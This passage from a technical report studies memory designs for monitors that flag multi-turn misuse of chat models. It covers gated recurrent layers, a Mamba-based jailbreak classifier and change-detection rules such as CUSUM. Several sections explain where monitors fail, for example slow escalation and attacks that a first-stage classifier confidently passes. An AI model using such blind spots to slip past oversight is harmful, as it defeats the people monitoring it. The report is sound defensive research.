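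Suppose the table holds two items from the invented conversation. The former partner's wish for no contact has key (1, 0) and value 0.8, and the man's bad temper has key (0, 1) and value 0.6. He then reports that his team won after all, which gives his temper a new value of −0.4.

| Update | Wish for no contact | Temper |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mamba-2, α = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
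| Mamba-2, α = 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Gated delta rule, α = 1, β = 1 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Mamba-2 applies the same decay to everything in its memory, so it can't clear the old temper without also losing the wish. If it keeps both, the old temper distorts the new one. The gated delta rule can replace the temper and leave the wish unchanged. When the subject changes completely, it can also clear the whole table by setting α near 0.

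The overwrite leaves the wish intact because the two keys don't overlap. If the football message had the key (0.6, 0.8), the wish would read −0.02 after the same overwrite. A table can have only as many keys that don't overlap as there are numbers in each key, and Yang and colleagues note that collisions are unavoidable beyond that point.

They compared how well models of 1.3 billion parameters find an item hidden in a long text. The table below gives the scores as percentages. DeltaNet uses the delta rule without the overall decay.

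| Model | Pass-key in 8K tokens | Number in 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 30.4 | 56.2 |
| DeltaNet | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 |

DeltaNet did best at retrieving the pass-key but far worse at retrieving the number, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that it lacks a quick way to clear irrelevant text. Gated DeltaNet did well on both, but its score on the number fell to 29.6% when the text grew to 8K tokens. A long conversation can easily reach that length, which is about twenty turns of 400 tokens.

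The gated delta rule still uses β_t to control both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate gates for decay, erasing and writing. Similarly, the LSTM has separate gates for forgetting and writing, while the GRU uses one gate for both.

### The chat model's memory and the monitor's memory

Large language models from 2025 and 2026 contain these layers. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters in its main network. Of its layers that pass information between tokens, three of every four use the gated delta rule and the fourth uses attention. In a gated delta rule layer, the input sets both gates. Like Mamba's, the decay gate is the exponential of a negated step size that the model computes with softplus.

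NVIDIA uses Mamba-2 instead. The models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) consist mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers in between. Mixture-of-experts layers send each token through only part of the network. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) presents another hybrid of Mamba and transformer layers. Lahoti and colleagues also cite hybrids from Kimi and Tencent's Hunyuan team.

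The developers keep some attention because it can look up individual earlier tokens, which a fixed-size memory cannot always reproduce exactly. Combining the two doesn't seem to reduce general ability. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model and averaged each one's scores on nine benchmarks. The hybrid with the gated delta rule averaged 53.8, compared with 51.2 for a hybrid whose other layers attended only to the last 128 tokens and 49.9 for a model with attention in every layer. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter hybrid outscored a transformer trained on the same data in 7 of 15 tasks and came within one point in 4 more.

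These benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they don't measure how well a model retains signs of misuse. A chat model's gates learn mainly from predicting text. They keep the remark about the former partner to the extent that it helps predict later text, and the attention layers can still retrieve it if the recurrent layers lose it.

A separate monitor has its own memory and learns from conversations that people or programs have labelled as attacks or as benign. A company can pair a monitor that has a gated memory with a chat model that has none, or a stateless monitor with a chat model that has many Mamba layers.

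Both kinds of memory are hard to edit. *TokenGate* (2026) describes a method that speeds up language models by dropping less useful tokens from their stored context. In Qwen3.5-2B, the method can drop tokens from the attention layers' store but not from the gated delta layers, which merge all tokens into one matrix. If a user pastes a threatening line from a film script and then explains where it came from, a monitor that re-reads the transcript can leave the line out next time. A recurrent monitor has to overwrite the line's effect or rebuild its state from the remaining text.

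### A small Mamba model as a safety classifier

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Mamba as a monitor for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around an assistant's safety rules. Their system, GuardChain, has three stages. A list of text patterns catches obvious cases, a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies handles most of the rest, and a Mamba model with 129 million parameters judges the prompts that the lightweight classifier cannot classify with confidence.

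The Mamba model scores single prompts rather than conversations. Its gates operate across the tokens of one prompt, and it carries nothing over to the next. It was trained on prompts of up to 512 tokens, which is little more than one message of the length assumed above.

Majhi and colleagues also ran each classifier alone on three tests: new prompts from the same nine sources as the training data, prompts from five sources withheld from training, and prompts with disguised spelling. LightGBM is a decision-tree classifier that uses word frequencies, and Gemma-2B is a fine-tuned transformer. The table lists the F1 scores.

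| Test | Mamba | LightGBM | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Withheld sources | 0.981 | 0.412 | 0.795 |
| Disguised spelling | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.687 |

Attacks make up 97% of that test, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 0.985, slightly above Mamba's 0.981. Mamba caught 97.5% of the attacks but also flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts. On the first test, its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 4%. With only 100 benign prompts, the 42% is a rough estimate, but a monitor with anything near that rate would be unusable on ordinary traffic.

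The comparison with Gemma-2B may also be uneven. Majhi and colleagues selected one Mamba checkpoint for all their tests. The training mix for the first test contains prompts from all nine sources, including the five withheld in the second, and training Gemma-2B on that mix raised its F1 on the second test from 0.795 to 0.997. Mamba's lead therefore depends on whether it was also trained on prompts from those five sources.

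Mamba's speed is a clearer advantage, at least on suitable hardware. It took 24 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor, half as long as Gemma-2B. Without a graphics processor, the software processed tokens one at a time, and each prompt took about 1.7 seconds.

Majhi and colleagues built a multi-turn test of 500 five-turn attacks, each ending in a known jailbreak prompt, but ran only stateless classifiers on it. LightGBM flagged every conversation, usually by turn two. A support vector machine, which also used word frequencies, didn't flag 71% of them until the final prompt. Majhi and colleagues attribute LightGBM's perfect score partly to the fixed templates the conversations followed. Because all 500 conversations were attacks, the test can't measure false positive rates.

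The GuardChain paper suggests carrying Mamba's hidden state from turn to turn as future work. The order of GuardChain's stages would then need to change, because Mamba receives only the prompts that a lightweight classifier is unsure about. On the withheld sources, that classifier confidently passed 72% of the attacks, so Mamba never received them, and the full pipeline scored only 0.573. In the invented conversation, such a classifier would probably pass the remark about the former partner with confidence, because the remark contains no request. The remark would then never enter the memory, however well the gates worked.

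## Should a gate look only at the new message, or also at the memory?

A monitor should write the address question from turn eight strongly into its memory if earlier turns show that the man's former partner has asked him not to contact her, but only weakly if they show that he wants to resend a wedding invitation. A gate that takes only the new message as input, like the one in Mamba's memory layer, computes the same write strength in both cases. A GRU's gates can compute different strengths because they also take the old hidden state as input.

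A monitor with an input-only gate can still take the past into account, because the remark about the former partner may still be in memory and the final score can combine it with the question. But the past can't affect how much of the question the monitor stores. In a one-number memory, the keep factor also depends only on the new message, so each time two conversations receive the same message, the gap between their stored values shrinks by that factor.

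In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra and colleagues compare three models that share one update rule and differ only in what the gate reads. With g_t for the gate, each coordinate of memory follows

```
h_t = (1 + g_t A) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

input gate:   g_t = σ(w x_t + b)
state gate:   g_t = σ(v h_(t-1) + b)
dual gate:    g_t = σ(w x_t + v h_(t-1) + b)
```

With A = −1, the first line is the GRU's weighted average of old memory and new content. Each coordinate has its own A, w, v and b, and its gate depends on no other coordinate of the memory. A GRU's gate depends on all of them, so a wish for no contact stored in one coordinate can open the gate of another.

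The table applies the three gates to a single coordinate that represents how worrying the conversation is. Its value is 0.60 after the remark about the former partner and 0.10 after the wedding story. The address question has a value of 1, and the joke about burnt toast has a value of 0. The weights are invented: w = 6 and b = −6 for the input gate; v = 8 and b = −3 for the state gate; and w = 6, v = 8 and b = −9 for the dual gate.

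| Gate | Address question after the remark | Address question after the wedding story | Toast joke after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Dual | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The input gate rightly ignores the joke, but on the address question it narrows the gap between the two histories from 0.50 to 0.25. The state gate widens the gap to 0.75, but it opens for any message that follows the remark, so the joke nearly erases the memory. The dual gate opens only when both the new message and the history are worrying.

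### What one number can and cannot remember

Zattra and colleagues prove that the choice of gate can determine whether a model can solve a task. They use the induction-head task, the type of recall test that Gu and Dao gave Mamba. A trigger symbol appears twice, first somewhere in the sequence and then at the end. The model must name the symbol that came right after the first trigger and ignore that same symbol anywhere else.

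With A = −1, v = 1 and b = 0, a state-gated memory of a single number can solve this task perfectly for any vocabulary of at least two symbols and any sequence of at least three. Each symbol has a number, and the model answers with the symbol whose number is closest to the final memory.

In the proof, R is a large number, the memory starts at −R, the trigger has the value e^(1.5R), and the ordinary symbols have the values −2R − 2, −2R − 3 and so on. With R = 6 and two ordinary symbols, P and Q, the trigger T is about 8,103, P is −14 and Q is −15. The sequence P, T, Q, P, T, whose correct answer is Q, then runs as follows.

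| Step | Symbol | Gate | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | −6.00 |
| 1 | P | 0.0025 | −6.02 |
| 2 | T | 0.0024 | 13.64 |
| 3 | Q | 0.999999 | −15.00 |
| 4 | P | 0.0000003 | −15.00 |
| 5 | T | 0.0000003 | −15.00 |

At the start the gate is almost closed, so ordinary symbols barely change the memory. The trigger is so large that even 0.24% of it makes the memory positive, which opens the gate for the next symbol. Q then replaces nearly everything in memory. Because Q is strongly negative, it closes the gate far more tightly than before. The second trigger moves the memory by only 0.002, compared with almost 20 for the first.

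The theorem shows that suitable settings exist but, as Zattra and colleagues point out, not whether training can find them or whether they still work when a computer rounds its arithmetic.

Their second theorem shows that input gating fails on a task with just three symbols and five positions. It covers every one-number memory of the form h_t = a(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t), where a is strictly between −1 and 1 and a and b depend only on the current symbol. The theorem assumes that the model decides by applying a threshold to the final memory, or to any quantity that always rises or always falls with it.

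The proof is easiest to follow when every symbol has a keep factor of 0.5. The correct answer is P for the sequences TPQQT, QQTPT and QPTPT, and Q for QPTQT and TQPPT. The average of the first three final memories, with weights 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, always equals the average of the other two, with weights 4/7 and 3/7, whatever amount each symbol writes to the memory. A threshold that separated the P memories from the Q memories would also separate these averages, so no such threshold exists. Zattra and colleagues find a similar balance for every permitted combination of keep factors, so no choice of input gate avoids the problem.

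### Tests with larger memories

The theorems cover only memories that hold one number, so Zattra and colleagues also trained models with 64 input features and eight memory numbers per feature. They used a single recurrent layer, without the other parts of a Mamba block. The induction-head test used 1,024 symbols and sequences of length 128, and training ran for up to 32 million sequences.

The second test was Gu and Dao's selective copying task, in which a few symbols are scattered among 100 blanks. Whether to store the current symbol depends only on that symbol, which should favour an input gate. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy, in percent, over three random starting points. "Bias" is the constant b.

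| Gate | Induction head, no bias | Induction head, bias | Copying five symbols, no bias | Copying five symbols, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.53 ± 0.23 | 0.53 ± 0.46 | 26.7 ± 19.2 | 76.5 ± 22.3 |
| State | 83.6 ± 5.0 | 32.7 ± 38.6 | 9.0 ± 1.4 | 27.5 ± 9.2 |
| Dual | 99.6 ± 0.4 | 99.5 ± 0.6 | 88.1 ± 2.2 | 97.2 ± 2.7 |

On the induction-head test, the input gate did little better than guessing, which would score about 0.1%. Mamba's recurrent core, without the rest of its block, reached only 2.0% with about seven times as many parameters as the input-gated and state-gated models with a bias. The dual gate has only a quarter to a third more parameters than either of the other two gates, depending on whether there is a bias.

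The copying results are less clear. With only two symbols to copy, every gate scored above 95%. With five, a sequence counted as correct only if all five symbols were right, which magnifies small differences in accuracy per symbol. If errors were independent, the state gate's 27.5% would correspond to about 77% per symbol, and the input gate's 76.5% to about 95%. The input gate's results also varied widely across only three runs. The dual gate's lead over the input gate is convincing without a bias, but less certain when a bias is included.

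Adding a bias lowered the state gate's accuracy from 83.6% to 32.7%, even though a model with a bias can do everything that one without a bias can do by setting b to 0. To find out why, Zattra and colleagues took models already trained without a bias, added one that started at 0, and trained them again for just as long. Accuracy rose to 99.4%, but models given the same extra training without a bias reached 97.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra training. The bias makes a good solution harder to find from a random start, but does no harm once the model is near one.

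All the biases started at 0, which leaves a gate half open when its other inputs are near 0. Tallec and Ollivier's chrono initialisation would start them at negative values to give the gate a longer memory. This might make training from scratch easier, but the experiments don't test it.

Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025) had already introduced the state gate without a bias, under the name COFFEE, in *Context-Selective State Space Models*. They motivate it with the number 111.11, in which the same digit is worth a hundred or a hundredth depending on its position. On a smaller induction-head task with seven symbols and sequences of length 16, they changed Mamba's recurrent core step by step. The original core scored 69%, a simplified version without state feedback 74%, and the same version with state feedback over 99%. When they removed the sigmoid from the feedback, accuracy fell to 16%,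 about the level of guessing. The improvement therefore came from the nonlinear feedback.

COFFEE scored lower, at 78%, when the trigger was two symbols in a row. This may matter for a monitor, because the warning sign in a conversation is often a combination of messages, but that is an inference from tests on sequences of abstract symbols.

### The cost in training speed

A model whose gate reads the memory can't use Mamba's parallel scan directly, because each keep factor depends on the previous state, as in a GRU.

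One workaround is to guess the memory at every step and then correct the guesses. The program checks how far each guess is from what the update rule would produce, then corrects all the guesses together with Newton's method, which approximates the rule by a straight line around the current guess. Each round of corrections is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute it. The rounds repeat until the guesses match what the rule produces.

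The amount of computation in each round depends on how the memory's coordinates affect one another. If every coordinate can influence every other, the computation per step grows with the cube of the memory's size, which is about 134 million for the 512 numbers in the experiments above. In the state-gated and dual-gated models, each coordinate depends only on its own past, so the computation grows in proportion to the memory's size. However, Zattra and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments one step at a time and left testing the parallel method's practical speed for later work.

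A monitor that updates once per turn probably loses little by giving up the parallel scan. It would need 49 sequential steps to process the longest attack in DeepContext's test set, while a monitor that updated after every token would need 19,600, assuming 400 tokens per turn. In a live conversation the messages arrive in sequence anyway, so the parallel scan offers little advantage between turns.

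### Gating by surprise

Another way to involve the memory is to predict the next input from it and set the gate according to how wrong the prediction was. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *KOSS*, base such a model on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The filter updates its estimate by the rule

```
new estimate = prediction + K × (observation - predicted observation)
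```

The term in brackets is the surprise, which engineers call the innovation. The gain, K, works like a write strength. Suppose a monitor predicts a worry level of 0.2 and the new message scores 0.8. With K = 0.75 the estimate rises to 0.65, and with K = 0.1 it rises only to 0.26.

In the classical filter, K depends on how uncertain the prediction is and how noisy the measurements are. If the filter observes the tracked quantity directly, with prediction variance P and noise variance R, K = P/(P + R). This formula doesn't include the size of a particular surprise. KOSS (Kalman-Optimal Selective State Spaces) instead trains a network to compute K from the surprise, on the grounds that the surprise reflects the error in the memory. That is a reasonable design, but despite the name, the learned gain doesn't inherit the filter's guarantee of optimality.

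Wang and colleagues tested KOSS on a harder form of selective copying, in which the model had to remember 16 symbols from a sequence of 4,096 that also contained decoys resembling them. With half as many decoys as relevant symbols, KOSS reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for Mamba and 17.2% for S4, an older state-space model with fixed parameters. Decoys represent a monitor's input better than blanks do, since an innocent question about an address resembles a dangerous one.

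KOSS recovers some parallelism by dividing the sequence into segments. Within a segment, the gates use the memory from the end of the previous segment, so KOSS can process all the steps together. On electricity-transformer data, KOSS's forecasting error was up to 23% lower than Mamba's with segments of one step. With segments half as long as the input, KOSS was as fast as Mamba and its error was still 14% lower. With segments of 32 steps, its scan was five to ten times slower than Mamba's.

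A token-level monitor could make each turn one segment. For every token of the address question, the gate could then use the memory from the end of turn seven. But KOSS also estimates how fast its input is changing, using a Fourier transform that depends on later inputs as well as earlier ones. A live monitor would have to wait for the whole message or replace this estimation step.

It is also unclear whether surprise is a good signal of misuse. A harmless change of subject, from leeks to football, is surprising, and an attacker who escalates slowly may keep every message close to the prediction. Training could adjust the gain to allow for this, but KOSS was tested mainly on forecasting. Even there, the evidence for gating by surprise is mixed. Wang and colleagues write that every replacement for it made forecasts worse, but in their results attention gave lower errors on the weather data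 at all four forecasting distances.

### What carries over to real models and monitors

A complete Mamba model has other ways around the limits of an input gate. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the model computes its step size from the result. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) notes that this gives the gate some context, but only within a limited range.

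That range is enough for the induction-head task, where the answer comes right after the trigger. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single simplified layer can learn to recall such pairs without a gate. A convolution over two tokens joins each symbol to the one before it. The memory stores the pair, and a later occurrence of the first symbol retrieves the second. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) constructs exact solutions to a recall task within the Mamba architecture, including one whose memory layer has no input-dependent gate.

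Extra layers also help, because a later layer's input contains information from an earlier layer's memory. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) proves that a two-layer state-space model can solve the induction-head task. Gu and Dao's full Mamba block reached 99.8% on their version of selective copying. The 2.0% and the impossibility theorem therefore describe an isolated layer and a one-number memory, not Mamba as developers use it.

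None of these experiments used conversations. The only real-world data in the 2026 comparison of the three gates were images of handwritten digits, which the models read row by row and column by column in both directions. The models classified between 95% and 96% of the images correctly with each of the three gates. Like a digit classifier, a monitor has to give a whole sequence a single label, so the choice of gate may matter less for monitoring than the induction-head results suggest.

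The case for using a dual gate in a monitor is therefore inferred from artificial tasks. It is strongest for a small monitor with a single recurrent layer that updates once per turn. A convolution over two neighbouring turns would not connect the remark in turn two with the question in turn eight, and a dual gate's slower training would matter little. DeepContext's GRU already has dual gates, and replacing it with a single input-gated layer would speed up training but lose them.

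## How much should the memory forget?

Training finds gate values that reduce a monitor's errors on its training data, but it doesn't show what those values should be. A designer can work that out with probability theory after stating how a user's intent behaves during a conversation. The memory should forget nothing if intent never changes, and a good deal if it comes and goes.

### If intent never changes

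Suppose a classifier marks each turn as suspicious or quiet. In this invented example, it marks 5% of turns as suspicious in benign conversations and 25% in attacks, where the other turns are padding. A suspicious turn is then five times as probable under an attack as under benign use, and a quiet turn is 0.79 times as probable (0.75/0.95). The natural logarithm of each ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, which is 1.61 for a suspicious turn and −0.24 for a quiet one.

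If a conversation is either an attack throughout or benign throughout, and its turns are otherwise independent, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

```
log-odds now = log-odds at the start + LLR_1 + LLR_2 + ... + LLR_n
```

The conversation about leeks and the former partner has two suspicious turns and six quiet ones. Its total is 2 × 1.61 − 6 × 0.24, or about 1.8, so this pattern is about six times as probable in an attack as in a conversation that isn't one. If one conversation in 100 is an attack, the probability rises from 1% to about 6%. The order of the turns makes no difference, so the remark in turn two counts as much as the question in turn eight, and the correct keep factor is exactly 1.

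The one-number memory at the start of this report could not use a keep factor of 1, because every score was positive and small talk added up to a false alarm. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average on benign turns, so with that as the score, harmless chat lowers the total. Some of the forgetting in a monitor may therefore only make up for scores that are positive on benign turns when they should be negative on average.

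The plain sum fails when a user's intent turns harmful halfway through a conversation. Forty quiet turns before the attack lower the total by about 9.5. The attack then raises it by about 0.225 per turn on average, because three in four attack turns are also quiet. It would therefore take about 42 turns of attack to bring the total back to where it started.

### If intent can change between turns

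Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the best rule for evidence whose source may switch between two alternatives. H, the hazard rate, is the probability of a switch between one observation and the next. If p is the probability of an attack after the last turn, the probability before the next message arrives is

```
p' = (1 - H) p + H (1 - p)
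```

The first term covers an attacker who is still attacking, and the second a benign user who has just started. With L for the log-odds of an attack, the full update is

```
L_n  = ψ(L_(n-1)) + LLR_n
ψ(L) = log[ ((1 - H) e^L + H) / (H e^L + 1 - H) ]
```

ψ is the log-odds form of p', the belief that the monitor carries forward. With H = 0, ψ(L) equals L and the rule is the plain sum, a perfect memory. With H = 0.5, p' is 0.5 whatever came before, so only the latest turn counts.

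Between these extremes, the rule caps p' at 1 − H, even if the monitor assigns an attack a probability of 1. With H = 0.05, the cap is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1.

| Odds of an attack after the last turn | Odds carried forward, H = 0.05 | Share of log-odds kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 | 82% |
| 100 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 32% |

For beliefs close to even odds, the keep factor is about 1 − 2H, which is 90% here. That corresponds to a GRU write strength of 0.10 and a half-life of 6.6 turns. The write strength of 0.05 used earlier in this report would suit a hazard rate of 0.025.

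No constant keep factor reproduces the whole table, because the right amount of forgetting depends on how strong the belief already is. Glaze and colleagues found that a constant leak comes close to the ideal rule when evidence is weak, but that adding up evidence without a leak, up to a fixed ceiling, comes closer when evidence is strong. The ideal rule always adds new evidence at full strength, and its keep factor depends on the memory, not on the new message. This is a theoretical reason to give a gate the memory's state as input.

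A monitor needs separate hazard rates for starting and stopping an attack. With a single rate, the rule drifts towards a 50% probability of attack when turns carry no evidence either way, which is far too high for a service where attacks are rare. If a benign user starts an attack with probability 0.001 per turn and an attacker stops with probability 0.05 per turn, the probability of attack settles at about 2%. The ceiling stays at 19 to 1, because it depends only on the stopping rate.

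Somebody also has to know these rates. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) notes that an observer who doesn't know them would have to go back over all earlier observations at each step, instead of updating a running belief. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) adds that when the rates are unequal, the observer must keep a separate count for each kind of change. It also reports that assuming a wrong rate doesn't always hurt performance much.

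People learn such rates only partly. Glaze and colleagues asked 48 people to judge which of two sources had produced each point on a screen, while the hazard rate varied from 0.05 to 0.95. For 34 of them, the ideal rule fitted their choices better than a constant leak did. But the rates people seemed to assume varied only about 0.4 times as much as the true ones, so they forgot too quickly when changes were rare.

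Small gated networks predict better than simple rules, at least on a simple problem. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault and Meyniel (2021) trained GRUs with 11 units to predict the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones, where the probability of a one jumped at random moments. On a scale from 0% for chance to 100% for the ideal predictor, the GRUs averaged 99%. The better of the two simple rules tested, a leaky count of past items, fell short of the ideal by five times as much.

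Networks without gates fell six times as far short as the GRU, and networks whose units received no input from one another fell four times as far short. GRUs trained on more changeable sequences also revised their predictions more. A network can therefore learn to forget nearly the right amount without being given the hazard rate. However, the jumps here came at a constant rate, and the test sequences followed the same process as the training sequences.

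### If an attack, once begun, does not end

Setting the stopping rate to zero removes the ceiling. A conversation then starts out benign, turns into an attack between any two turns with probability ρ, and stays one. The ideal update for this case is due to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. In terms of the odds of an attack, it is

```
new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 - ρ) × likelihood ratio of the new turn
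```

Under Shiryaev's rule, turns without evidence never lower suspicion. They raise it slightly, because an attack could have begun at any of them. Suppose the odds of an attack are 100 to 1 after turn two and the next six turns carry no evidence. Shiryaev's rule with ρ = 0.01 then gives 106 to 1, while the switching rule with H = 0.05 gives about 3 to 1. Xie and colleagues state that if the chance of onset is the same at every turn, raising an alarm once the probability from Shiryaev's rule passes a suitable threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

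Both models can apply within one conversation, which gives a probabilistic reason for a GRU to have both slow and fast coordinates. The wish for no contact has a stopping rate close to zero, while the man's bad temper may end at any turn. News that he and his former partner have made up would count as evidence against an attack, not as forgetting.

### CUSUM

Shiryaev's rule needs a value for ρ. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does without one:

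```
W_n = max(0, W_(n-1) + LLR_n)       alarm when W_n ≥ b
```

The CUSUM statistic W adds up evidence like the plain sum but never falls below zero. Xie and colleagues show that W equals the largest total over any unbroken run of turns ending with the current one. CUSUM discards any evidence of innocence that would push W below zero, but keeps evidence of guilt until later turns outweigh it. Forty turns of small talk therefore can't offset misuse that comes after them.

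Suppose the threshold is 3. One user's turns each carry evidence of +0.5, while another user sends a single message worth +2, followed by benign turns worth −0.5 each.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady evidence of +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| One spike, then benign turns | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The steady evidence triggers the alarm on the sixth turn, and the spike is gone after four benign turns. A stateless monitor with a threshold between 0.5 and 2 would flag the spike and miss the steady attack.

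CUSUM can also forget too much. With the classifier from the start of this section, the remark in turn two raises W to 1.61, five quiet turns lower it to 0.43, and the address question raises it to 2.04. If attackers used less small talk, so that 60% of their turns were suspicious instead of 25%, a suspicious turn would add 2.48 and a quiet one would subtract 0.86. W would then fall to zero by turn five and be 2.48 at turn eight, the same as if the man had never mentioned his former partner. The right rate of forgetting therefore depends on how much small talk attackers use.

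CUSUM is attractive because of a theorem about its average delay in detecting a change, in the worst case over when the change occurs and what came before it. Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms must be very rare, this delay is close to the shortest that any rule with the same limit on false alarms can achieve. Later work showed that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal. The theorem assumes that turns are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known one after it, and that the change is permanent.

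The same theory gives a rough minimum delay:

```
delay ≈ ln(average number of benign turns between false alarms) / evidence per attack turn
```

For one false alarm per 1,000 benign turns, the numerator is 6.9. The classifier that marks 25% of attack turns and 5% of benign ones yields evidence of 0.225 per attack turn, so even the best rule would need about 31 turns. The attacks in DeepContext's test set have a median length of seven turns. Catching an attack within seven turns would require evidence of about 1 per turn, and improving the memory cannot provide that much. These turn counts are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

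### Averaging and adding

The switching rule, Shiryaev's rule and CUSUM all add new evidence to what they carry forward. The GRU's last equation takes a weighted average instead. Xie and colleagues list a detector of this type, the exponentially weighted moving average, which multiplies the new score by λ and the old average by 1 − λ.

An average of equal scores s never exceeds s, but a leaky sum that keeps 90% of its total and adds s at each turn approaches 10s. The table uses s = 0.4 and λ = 0.1.

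| Turns | Moving average | Leaky sum, keep 90% | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.64 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.61 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 3.51 | 8.0 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 4.00 | none |

With a constant keep factor, the leaky sum is always ten times the average, so the two give the same alarms if the average's threshold is ten times lower. The choice between a sum and an average also arises with peak-plus-accumulation scoring, in the section on simpler rules.

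When gates vary between turns, a GRU and an LSTM accumulate repeated evidence differently. Suppose the gate opens to 0.9 for each of two suspicious turns whose candidate is 0.8, and stays shut in between. The first turn brings a GRU coordinate to 0.72. The second raises it only to 0.79, because writing the second erases 90% of the first, so the coordinate is almost the same after two suspicious turns as after one. An LSTM with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0.9 for those two turns goes from 0.72 to 1.44.

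Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) showed in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that an LSTM can count by setting its forget and input gates both to 1 and adding or subtracting 1. A GRU coordinate cannot count without limit, because it averages its old value with a tanh candidate and so stays between −1 and 1. An LSTM whose forget and input gates must sum to 1 cannot count without limit either.

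They tested this by training networks with ten coordinates to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on up to 100 of each letter, the LSTM remained correct up to 256. The GRU began to accept strings with one extra b at 39 a's, well inside its training range. On a test set full of near misses, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. With a third letter added, the scores were 98.6% and 86.9%.

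A GRU can partly escape the limit through its candidate, which may include the old value. With both gates at 1 and suitable weights, the update becomes

```
h_t = tanh(h_(t-1) + evidence)
```

This sums the evidence almost exactly while h is small. Suppose the network stores evidence at a tenth of its size, so each turn of +0.5 adds about 0.05 to h. After six turns h is 0.283, close to the true 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 triggers the alarm on the right turn. If the evidence continues, h levels off near 0.50. Weiss and colleagues say such counting is possible within a bounded range but hard to learn and keep stable, because the network must hold intermediate values precisely instead of pushing its gates fully open or shut.

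A monitor only needs to count within a bounded range. CUSUM counts from zero to its threshold, and the switching rule never carries forward more than its ceiling. Real counters are limited too. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that what a recurrent network can recognise depends on the arithmetic a proof assumes, and that a network whose numbers take finitely many values behaves as a machine with finitely many states. For conversations of fifty turns, the tied gates of a GRU make training harder more than they limit what the network can do in principle.

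### A recurrent network as a learned CUSUM

CUSUM requires the probability of each message under attack and under benign use, and nobody can write down those two distributions. A network can learn a substitute from labelled examples. Itkin (2026) studies this approach for a different problem in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, where a monitor checks a language model's answer token by token and is meant to raise an alarm soon after the model starts to make things up.

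The argument combines three known results. First, the best detector applies a threshold to the probability that the change has happened, and it can update that probability one token at a time. Second, a score trained with the usual classification loss approaches the log-likelihood ratio. Third, a large enough recurrent network can approximate the update. A recurrent network trained to label tokens therefore approaches the ideal detector as its errors approach zero, though this doesn't establish how close any particular trained network comes.

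Itkin tested a two-layer GRU on 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Each detector received the same 33 features per token, and its threshold allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens on average. The CUSUM in the last row subtracts a reference value from the GRU's log-odds for each token and adds up the results. The reference value is halfway between the average log-odds for faithful tokens and for hallucinated ones.

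| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset, in tokens | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score per token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score per token | 17.9 | 40% |
| GRU, threshold only | 13.4 | 30% |
| GRU with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The theoretical minimum is about 1.3 tokens (ln 100 divided by an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token). Part of the gap arises because the GRU's output score carried only 0.78 of those 3.5 units. The minimum is also probably too low, because the calculation treats neighbouring tokens as independent.

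Memory accounts for a small part of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear score saved another 4.5. Switching from that combination to the GRU saved 1.9 more, which is within the margin of error.

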